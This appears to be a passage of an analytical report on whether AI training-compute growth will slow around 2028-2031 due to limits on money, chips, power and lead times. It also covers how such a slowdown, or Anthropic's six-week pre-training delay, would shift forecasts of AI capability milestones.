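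Nesov's forecast also depends on AI not becoming a transformative commercial success, and sales have grown very fast since the forecast was made. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales reached an annual rate of $105 billion by August 2026, up from $30 billion in January. The total is imprecise, partly because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. If annual sales tripled each year, they would pass $900 billion by August 2028, and a $140 billion system would cost less than two months of sales. If growth instead fell to 1.6x a year, they would be about $690 billion in August 2030, less than the cost of one $770 billion system.

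### Can the whole industry keep up?

Once the top labs run out of other users' chips to take over, 4x growth would, by You's calculation, require the industry to more than double its capital expenditure every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. With performance per dollar improving 1.49x a year, spending would have to grow 2.7x a year (4 / 1.49), reaching $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030. The 2030 figure is between a sixth and a fifth of the world's current output. In You's view, growth like this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

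Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a TrendForce forecast that capital expenditure at nine American and Chinese cloud companies would rise 106 percent in 2026, to $957 billion, and another 60 percent in 2027. With better chips, 60 percent more spending would buy 2.4x as much new computing, close to the present 2.5x but far from 4x.

Longer-term forecasts imply much slower growth. S&P Global Market Intelligence expects Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to spend $5.8 trillion from 2026 to 2030, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected $770 billion for these companies in 2026. From that base, the five-year total implies average spending growth of only about 20 percent a year. New computing would then grow about 1.8x a year.

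Such forecasts have been too low so far. Wall Street's consensus for AI capital expenditure in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). The S&P total itself was $5.3 trillion in August. Analysts tend to be cautious about years for which companies have not announced budgets, so the 20 percent figure is weak evidence of a coming slowdown.

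The companies' accounts are better evidence. Epoch AI found that the five companies' capital expenditure had grown about 70 percent a year since 2023, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment, had grown 23 percent. At those rates, capital expenditure would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. This may have happened slightly earlier, since Advisor Perspectives (2026) found spending above cash flow by the second quarter. On these trends, Oracle's spending already exceeds its cash flow, and Amazon's would do so in mid-2026, Alphabet's in early 2027, Meta's later that year and Microsoft's in 2028.

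The 70 percent growth in spending, multiplied by the 1.49x gain in performance per dollar, gives 2.5x a year, which is how fast the computing power of newly sold chips has been growing. If the companies could spend only what they earned, growth would fall to 1.23 × 1.49 = 1.8x a year, and new computing power would double every fourteen months instead of every nine.

### How much time borrowing buys

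For now, the companies can borrow. If they raise a dollar from outside for every dollar of cash flow, they double the money available. Spending that grows 1.7x a year would catch up with that doubled amount in ln 2 / ln(1.7/1.23) = 2.1 years, or by late 2028. Nesov expected spending to come under strain at about the same time, but based that date on the price of a single system.

If spending was $770 billion a year when the trends crossed, the funding gap would be about $360 billion after one year and $1.1 trillion after two. The Bank of England estimated that large cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Filling the 2028 gap with bonds alone would take more than a quarter of that market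 at its present size. The Bank warned that the scale of borrowing was making the financial system more vulnerable to setbacks.

S&P's credit analysts expect the strain to be temporary. In August they forecast that six companies, the five above and SpaceX, would spend more than they earned in 2026 and 2027 and recover by 2029, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). After the October earnings season, however, analysts added $189 billion to their spending forecasts for the five companies' fiscal years 2026 to 2028, but only $102 billion to their cash flow forecasts, according to 金融界.

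Labs can borrow too, despite their shorter track records. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for data centers and chips that Anthropic will use. Anthropic announced the plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt, and the chips serve as collateral.

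Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt, so lenders can recover most of their money if Anthropic stops paying. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75 percent interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5 percent. Because the unguaranteed lenders are also repaid last, Broadcom's guarantee lowers the interest rate by at most 2.75 percentage points. Google provides similar support for the $15.2 billion of loans for the buildings.

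Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading labs. The lenders hope to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the first deal's price per gigawatt, that would cost up to $690 billion, and guaranteeing the same share would require about $600 billion in guarantees. Either the suppliers would have to take on far more risk, or lenders would have to trust the labs to repay without that backing. The deal therefore shows that investors will fund tens of billions of dollars of expansion for a fast-growing lab, but it is weaker evidence that they will fund hundreds of billions.

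By contrast, The Information's account of a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips, describes capital, not compute, as the main bottleneck. That may well be true for such companies, which need outside money to grow and don't have the cash flow of Amazon or Google.

For the leading labs, chips and finished data centers were scarcer than money in 2026. Memory makers were sold out and the price of renting chips was rising, whereas sellers would have had trouble finding buyers if money had been the tighter limit. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes how AI companies short of computing power had to limit customers' use, raise prices, cut research or train smaller models. Anthropic, for example, restricted the use of Claude at peak hours.

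Serving customers may take a growing share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models grows 3.4x a year, while demand, measured in tokens, grows roughly 10x. The comparison is imprecise because nobody knows how large a model the average token comes from. But if demand keeps outgrowing capacity at that pace, doubling the world's capacity would relieve the shortage for less than eight months. A lab that sells all its spare chip time has a strong reason to postpone a giant training run.

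### Longer lead times

In 2025, Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued that computing would grow more slowly even if investors remained willing to fund it, because larger projects take longer to finish. Their table lists lab investments by size, with the longest task each involves.

| Main task | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
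| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

This is the basis for Epoch's estimate that lead times grow by a year for each tenfold increase in scale. Edelman and Ho thought OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing in 2025. If that grew 2.2x a year, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, they moved the date to about 2035.

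Adding one year for each tenfold increase would explain only about two years of this delay. The rest comes from delays accumulating. Edelman and Ho expected investors to increase spending in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to see what the new models earned before deciding whether to continue. A longer lead time postpones each of those decisions and every stage that follows. Investors have resisted skipping stages. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, he met with disbelief.

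Edelman and Ho were unsure how large the effect would be. Investors might learn to judge a model's value from tests before it goes on sale. Builders can also work faster, as xAI did in Memphis, and can apply for permits before they have the money. A government could pay to speed up the work further. Edelman and Ho allowed that a tenfold increase might add four months rather than eight, although the rest of their argument uses a year. They were confident only that lead times would grow.

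There was little sign of a slowdown by late 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts annual growth in compute spending at 3x for OpenAI and 4x for Anthropic, well above the 2.2x that Edelman and Ho assumed. At 3x a year, OpenAI's spending would grow from $15 billion in 2025 and pass $1 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has kept doubling every seven months. Edelman and Ho had expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but Meta now plans to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents running there by January 2028.

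This is only a partial test, because the tasks with the longest lead times have hardly begun to matter. The data centers that opened in 2026 used chips from existing factories. A new factory takes four to five years to build, and in that time a need for chips that grows 2.5x a year rises 39- to 98-fold. Companies would have to order factories for 2031 now, based on revenue they can't yet predict.

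### Published dates for each limit

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) gives the oldest detailed forecast of these limits. It extends a trend OpenAI identified in 2018, in which the compute used by the largest models doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5x a year. On that trend, one training run would cost more than US GDP in June 2026 if computing prices stayed the same. The date would move to November 2026 if performance per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

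Lohn and Musser also calculated that by the end of 2025 a single training run would need every data center's AI chips for three years. They assumed that about 35 million such chips reached data centers each year, but noted that even a tenfold error would move the date by only a year. Their assumption was too high by about that much, since Nvidia, which they credited with 80 percent of the market, reportedly shipped 2.64 million data center chips in 2022 and 3.76 million in 2023.

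Nobody expected these things to happen, and Lohn and Musser used them to argue that the trend would break within two to three years, if it had not already. They were right. On that trend, a training run at the end of 2021 would have used about a million petaFLOPS-days (8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP). More than a year later, GPT-4 used less than a quarter of that, which was about 1/80 of the trend's figure for that date. But there was still room for many years of growth at about 5x a year after the trend ended, so knowing that a trend will break doesn't help much in predicting how fast growth will be afterward.

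The table lists the main forecasts. The dates for chips and latency follow from Epoch AI's 2024 limits at 4x yearly growth.

| Limit | Forecast | Main assumption | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Lohn and Musser | compute grows 11.5x a year | December 2025 | growth slowed long before |
| Cost exceeds US economy | Lohn and Musser | compute grows 11.5x a year | June 2026 to May 2027 | growth slowed long before |
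| Cloud companies' cash flow | Epoch AI | spending grows 1.7x a year, cash flow 1.23x | third quarter of 2026 | reached; companies are borrowing |
| Public text | Villalobos and colleagues | datasets keep growing on trend | 2028 (range 2026 to 2032) | unclear; labs keep datasets secret |
| Money for one system | *Slowdown After 2028* | cost rises 2.35x a year; no transformative success | about 2029 | open; revenue has grown very fast |
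| Power | Epoch AI | compute grows 4x a year | 2030 | supply has grown faster than expected |
| Labs' share of chips | You | top two labs grow 4x a year, world 3x | about 2030 | could come sooner; world growth is nearer 2.5x |
| Chips | Epoch AI | compute grows 4x a year | 2031 | packaging has grown near the top of the range |
| Latency | Epoch AI | compute grows 4x a year | 2032 to 2034 | not yet tested |
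| Lead times | Edelman and Ho | a year more per tenfold increase | trillion-dollar cluster in 2035, not 2030 | no slowdown visible yet |

Most of the dates still ahead fall between 2028 and 2031, although the estimates behind them are very uncertain, because under exponential growth even a large error in a limit moves its date by only a few years. At 4x a year, a hundredfold error moves the date by ln 100 / ln 4 = 3.3 years. Epoch's range for a network of powered sites, from 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, spans that factor of 100. Its range for data, in which the highest estimate is more than 3,000 times the lowest, covers less than six years.

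The growth rate matters as much as the size of the limit. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, training runs would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in spring 2029 if they grew 5x a year and in late 2029 if they grew 4x. At 2.5x a year, the rate at which chip sales grow, they would not reach it until early 2032. At that slower rate, a hundredfold error in the estimated limit would move the date by five years.

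## What slower compute growth does to AI timelines

If training compute grows more slowly, AI capabilities will probably improve more slowly too. The delay to any one capability depends on how much compute it needs, when the slowdown begins, and whether better algorithms make up part of the loss.

### From compute to a date

If a forecaster estimates that a milestone needs *M* times today's compute, and compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the milestone should arrive after ln *M* / ln *g* years. A milestone that needs 1,000 times today's compute is ln 1,000 / ln 5 = 4.3 years away if compute grows 5x a year. At 1.4x a year, the rate Nesov expected once spending on the largest system stops rising, it is about 20 years away.

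Growth will more likely slow partway to the milestone. The table shows when the same milestone arrives if compute grows 5x a year for a while and then more slowly.

| 5x growth lasts | Arrival if growth drops to 2.5x | Arrival if growth drops to 1.4x |
|---|---|---|
| no time | 7.5 years | 20.5 years |
| 1 year | 6.8 years | 16.7 years |
| 2 years | 6.0 years | 13.0 years |
| 3 years | 5.3 years | 9.2 years |
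| 4.3 years | 4.3 years | 4.3 years |

Extra supply just before the slowdown therefore brings later milestones forward by far more than the few months it lasts. Doubling the supply keeps 5x annual growth going for another five months. At 1.4x a year, the same doubling of compute would take 2.1 years, so a milestone well beyond the slowdown arrives more than a year and a half sooner. A tenfold increase in supply brings it forward by 5.4 years. Milestones reached before the slowdown don't arrive any sooner. The savings are smaller if the slowdown is mild: if growth drops only to 2.5x a year, doubling the supply saves four months and a tenfold increase saves thirteen.

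How long a compute slowdown delays a milestone depends on whether algorithmic progress slows too. Suppose a milestone is 4.3 years away while compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, so effective compute grows 15x a year. If compute growth fell to 1.4x a year today and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow 4.2x a year and the milestone would be 8 years away. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute growth, the milestone would be 20 years away. Much of the disagreement about a compute slowdown is over which case is closer to the truth.

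*M* is hard to estimate. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts that early forecasters set it by comparing computers with the human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then revised this to 2040 in 1999. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report used a similar method, added algorithmic progress, and gave a median of 2050. A later model by Tom Davidson also included the help AI gives to AI research, and predicted 2040. Compute then grew and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and with the newer growth rates the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

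### Tying time horizons to compute

Newer forecasts usually extrapolate from what AI models can already do. The most common measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Whitfill and colleagues asked what would happen to that trend if compute growth slowed.

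In their model, the time horizon, *Y*, depends on effective compute (training compute *C* times the algorithmic multiplier *A*). The growth rate of the horizon is then

d ln *Y*/d*t* = *e* × (d ln *C*/d*t* + d ln *A*/d*t*),

where *e* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1 percent and algorithms stay the same. The innovation equation from the section on algorithms makes *A* grow λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of a lab's research compute, everything on the right grows in step with that total, and the equation becomes

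growth of *Y* = *e* × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute.

The horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so *e* must have been constant over that period. The horizon therefore rises as a fixed power of effective compute. If this power law continues to hold, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so half the rate of 5x a year is 2.2x a year. If horizons double every seven months when compute grows 5x a year, they would double every 12 months at 2.5x a year and every 33 months at 1.4x.

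Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks. The theory predicts parallel straight lines on a graph with logarithmic scales. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation among 30 data points when each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level.

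The lines flattened slightly for the largest models. One likely reason is that Meta trained all three Llama models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, on the same text, so the largest had relatively little text for its size. When the researchers used the Chinchilla formula to correct for this, the single slope explained 95 percent of the variation. They estimate that *e* is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8 if algorithms do not change.

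The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive. It tests only the link from training compute to the horizon. The forecast depends equally on the assumption that slower growth in experiments would slow algorithmic progress, which the fit doesn't test.

### The forecast under OpenAI's plans

To apply the model, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's spending on research compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and data from Epoch AI. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's spending projections, as reported by The Information. They assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate, and that after 2030 OpenAI's compute would keep growing at its 2029 to 2030 rate. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows about as fast as before until 2028 and then slows.

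If compute growth slows, a model that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend.

Slower compute growth delays harder milestones more, because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown. Suppose horizons double every seven months for three years and every 12.3 months after that. A milestone five doublings away arrives on time, one that is eight doublings away arrives 15 months late, and one that is eleven away arrives 31 months late. A model's horizon is shorter at 80 percent reliability than at 50 percent, so reaching a given task length at 80 percent takes more doublings.

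The results changed little when the model included human researchers, whose numbers might keep growing after compute slows. Halving compute growth then cut the growth of the horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. Allowing returns to diminish as compute grows, which fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, made the delays much longer. The delay to one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability rose from two years to seven. If returns do diminish, the delay in the main forecast is therefore a lower bound.

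### Time horizons in 2026

Since mid-2024, actual horizons have doubled every four months instead of every seven, and by July 2026 the best models often completed tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, according to Wiblin (2026) in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. If a working month is about 167 hours, one-month tasks were then 2.8 to 3.8 doublings away. At four months per doubling, models would reach them between June and October 2027, about two years earlier than on the seven-month trend and six years earlier than in the forecast with slower compute. The slowdown in OpenAI's plans begins after that, so on this trend it wouldn't delay one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability.

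When the doubling time for horizons fell from seven months to four, their growth rose from 3.3x a year to 8x. In the OpenAI data, compute and horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, so if their growth were strictly proportional, compute growth would also have had to rise to about 8x a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power only quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so something besides total compute must have lengthened the horizons.

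Reinforcement learning is the most likely cause of the faster pace. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, suggested that companies had scaled up reinforcement learning very quickly from 2024 and could not keep doing so once it took up most of their training compute. Kokotajlo therefore expected the pace to fall back toward its long-run average, but it had not done so by July 2026.

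Nobody can now measure the trend well, because the best models have reached the top of METR's scale and METR has not managed to build enough longer tasks. Wiblin also warns against reading too much into the horizons. They cover cleanly specified software work, which AI does best. The people METR hires to time the tasks are new to each codebase, and someone who knew the code might need as little as a tenth of the time in some cases. A model that succeeds half the time also won't complete every task if given enough attempts. METR's rule of thumb is that it always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest.

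### By about 2030 or much later

If compute growth falls sharply around 2030, before AI becomes transformative, getting there may take much longer. *Slowdown After 2028* makes this argument, forecasting that the next 2,000-fold increase in training compute would take until about 2050. Nesov adds that this increase would probably achieve less than the one from 2022 to 2028, since developers would have used up the natural text. If scaling to 2030 and the easier improvements built on it aren't enough, Nesov writes, the wait could last decades.

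Suppose nobody knows how much compute advanced AI needs, and a forecaster gives each tenfold increase a 20 percent chance of being enough. If compute grows 5x a year, it covers 0.7 of a tenfold increase annually, which gives a 14 percent chance of reaching advanced AI each year. At 1.4x, the chance is 3 percent. So if advanced AI hasn't arrived when growth slows, its expected date moves much later, even without new evidence that it is harder to build than people thought.

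In the replies, Nesov softened the forecast, agreeing with a reader that compute might grow about 1.55x a year after 2028 because the largest AI companies would keep getting richer and could slowly raise their spending. The second 2,000-fold increase would then arrive around 2045. Nesov expected a crash in the early 2030s first, rather than a smooth rise. The forecast assumes that training on reasoning doesn't work at scale and that no other major advance arrives. Nesov did not especially expect these assumptions to hold, but couldn't rule it out.

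Another reader thought the slowdown could be worse. Chips improve partly because their designers spend more on research each year. If sales stopped growing, research spending would too, and performance per dollar might hardly improve. Nesov replied that performance per dollar had kept improving for decades even though it was always hard to say what would drive the next gain, but agreed that the slowdown would be deeper if that improvement stopped.

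Wiblin reaches a similar conclusion by looking at chip production. Unless something new turns up before 2030, Wiblin expects AI capabilities to advance more slowly once developers can no longer divert more chips and memory from other products.

### Reasons the slowdown may come later or matter less

If compute growth slowed, AI progress would slow only after a delay. A reader of *Slowdown After 2028* pointed out that companies need time to learn how to use much larger training runs, and can keep finding better algorithms for a while with the chips they have. This reader expected that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not look much slower until 2031 or 2032. A low-confidence guess is that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if all growth in compute and hiring stopped at once.

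The equation used by Whitfill and colleagues implies a shorter lag. If β is 1 and algorithms are improving 3x a year when experimental compute stops growing, their rate of improvement halves in 11 months. A lag of two to three years requires a β of about 0.3 to 0.45, which means that new ideas get harder to find much more slowly than if β were 1. The equation also leaves out the time companies need to make good use of what they already own, so the true lag is probably longer than 11 months, though even a longer lag only delays the slowdown.

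Keeping old chips in use also reduces the slowdown. By the calculation in the section on money, if a lab's spending levels off, its total computing power still grows about fivefold over the next three years, while the newest system improves only 3.3-fold. That assumes the lab retires no chips, which looks less extreme than it once did. Wiblin reports that chips six to eight years old are still in very high demand, and that by July 2026 renting an H100, a 2022 design, cost more than it had two years earlier. But old chips help more with experiments and serving customers than with a lab's largest training run, which is harder to spread over many kinds of old hardware.

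AI may take over AI research before compute growth slows, and speed up software progress enough to make growth in chips much less important. The delays that Whitfill and colleagues forecast apply only if this does not happen. Estimates of the effect of fully automating research vary widely, even among people who expect it to happen. Wiblin thinks that if Anthropic replaced all its staff with AI, progress might become only twice as fast, because experiments would still need chips, or it might become 10 or 20 times as fast.

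### How the AI Futures Project models compute

The AI Futures Project has built the most detailed public model that includes this feedback. It estimates how much effective compute is needed for an automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. Training compute and researcher numbers follow projections made in advance. Software improves through experiments, which depend on compute, coding labor and "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. As AI systems improve, they supply more of the labor and eventually the taste, which speeds up software progress. In most of the model's simulations, software contributes more than half of the progress toward human-level AI.

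The group's December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounted for about one year of the difference. Treating experiment compute as a separate input added another year, and expecting less help from AI before full automation added two.

The shape of the time-horizon trend mattered more than any of these. Kokotajlo's version assumed that each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the last. Assuming instead that every doubling takes the same amount delayed the date by five years, to 2034.

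A variant from November 2026 gives a similar result. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) says the group's model has compute growing about 2.8x a year regardless of AI progress. ronbodkin kept that projection but assumed that AI improves only slowly at judging whether a promising result has real value, since such judgments are hard to check. This assumption alone delayed the arrival of AI that outperforms top human experts by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029.

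In August 2026 the group added a method that doesn't use time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the speedup at 2x and thought the gain, which is the speedup minus one, doubled every five months. Full automation corresponds to about 20x, so the gain has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The calculation doesn't include compute, but slower compute growth would presumably lengthen the gain's doubling time. If compute growth fell from 5x to 2.5x immediately, and the gain's doubling time lengthened by the same factor as compute's, the date would move to September 2029.

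### Forecasts with and without a long tail

The three forecasters' estimates from August 2026 show who expects a narrow window. The table gives the dates by which each forecaster put a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance on full coding automation, assuming that companies would go as fast as the technology allows. The last two columns convert these dates into the average chance per year that automation happens, given that it hasn't happened yet.

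| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% | Yearly chance before the median | Yearly chance after the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 51% | 49% |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 25% | 7% |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 20% | 4% |

Lifland's yearly chance falls by a factor of five after January 2030, similar to the fall from 14 to 3 percent in the earlier example. Halstead's also drops sharply, while Kokotajlo's hardly changes. Slower compute growth is probably not the only reason for the long tails. A forecaster who thinks current methods may lack something essential would also expect either an early success or a long wait. The group does expect growth in compute and staff to slow, though. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) said in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that this would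 slow progress before any help from automation.

The group's forecast dates moved steadily earlier over the year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, mostly because time horizons were doubling faster than the group had assumed. The largest change came after METR's November report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think AI able to replace all human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

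They calculated that METR's findings imply AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November. When they kept only the simulations that matched it, the median date for fully automated AI research became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The exact months deserve little weight because the group published quickly and warned of possible errors, and METR's estimate has a wide range. But if the forecasts are roughly right, the compute slowdown will come too late to delay these milestones.

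Others have also shortened their forecasts. Wiblin's moved about a year earlier over the first half of 2026. Wiblin now finds fully automated AI research plausible in 2028, but still sees a real chance that AI won't match people at most work until the mid-2030s. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but on November 13 Patel announced a change of mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Both dates fall before or near the start of a compute slowdown.

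Epoch AI's work leaves more time for compute growth to slow before human-level AI arrives. GATE, its model of AI and the economy, puts that arrival in 2034 at its central settings, according to the AI Futures Project. If Edelman and Ho are right about lead times, anything that requires a trillion-dollar cluster would be delayed by about five years.

Ege Erdil, who worked on Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits to scaling, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. A compute slowdown has a large effect over that period. If training compute grew 5x a year until the end of 2029 and 1.4x a year afterward, it would be about 5,000 times today's level by the end of 2040. At a steady 5x, it would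 reach that level in spring 2032, about eight years before Erdil's median date.

### What a six-week delay costs

In November 2026 Anthropic chose to delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which raises the reverse question of how much time AI progress loses when a training run starts late. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced the delay. He wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

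The AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller effect on AI progress. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or one day for every two to three weeks of delay.

This is mostly because, in the model, software drives most of the progress, and software research continues during the delay. Anthropic keeps all its chips, so those that would have been pre-training can run experiments or post-train existing models. Its researchers can still use the models they already have, and when the run starts in January, it can use everything they have learned in the meantime. If algorithms improve 3x a year, six weeks of progress makes each FLOP about 13 percent more effective. The company does suffer a one-time loss, because improvements that need a new pre-trained model take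 effect six weeks later and researchers have to work with slightly weaker AI until then.

Measures that apply to every model, or that reduce research compute, have much larger effects in the group's modeling. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day wait as an experiment. The table compares the modeled delays. The last row is a rough estimate from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

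| Measure | Modeled delay |
|---|---|
| One pre-training run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 2 months to the first, 3.5 to 5 months to the second |
| Capabilities research limited to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 | about a year to an intelligence explosion |

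Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model for superintelligence and found that the 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126 days. They say the delays aren't longer because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

The cap on research compute has the largest effect because it takes chips away from experiments. In an example by Larsen and Dean, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research. Cutting that share to 15 percent leaves less than a quarter of the research compute. If the company's total compute grows 2.8x a year, its research compute returns to its old level in 1.4 years (ln(64/15) / ln 2.8), roughly in line with the estimated one-year delay.

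In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a single late training run would also have a small effect, because the time horizon depends on total research compute, and Anthropic's stays the same. The two models differ on the effect of a lasting slowdown in chip growth. Such a slowdown matters much less if AI can soon improve software by itself.

The estimate of two to three days may be too low if pre-training matters more than the model assumes. Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. Wiblin describes a case where one large pre-training run probably had a big effect. Anthropic's Mythos model, reportedly about five times as large as its predecessors, made six months of progress on the company's capability index in three months. Progress returned to its earlier pace over the following two months. If the next model brings a similar jump, delaying it by six weeks would delay the jump by up to six weeks,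 unless post-training on older models could make up some of the difference. However, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, listed advances made outside pre-training as a weakness of his own proposal to limit pre-training.

The figure also covers only the late start of the run. A reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work at the same time. That would slow the software research, which is assumed to continue in the model, so Anthropic's measures together could delay it by more than a few days.
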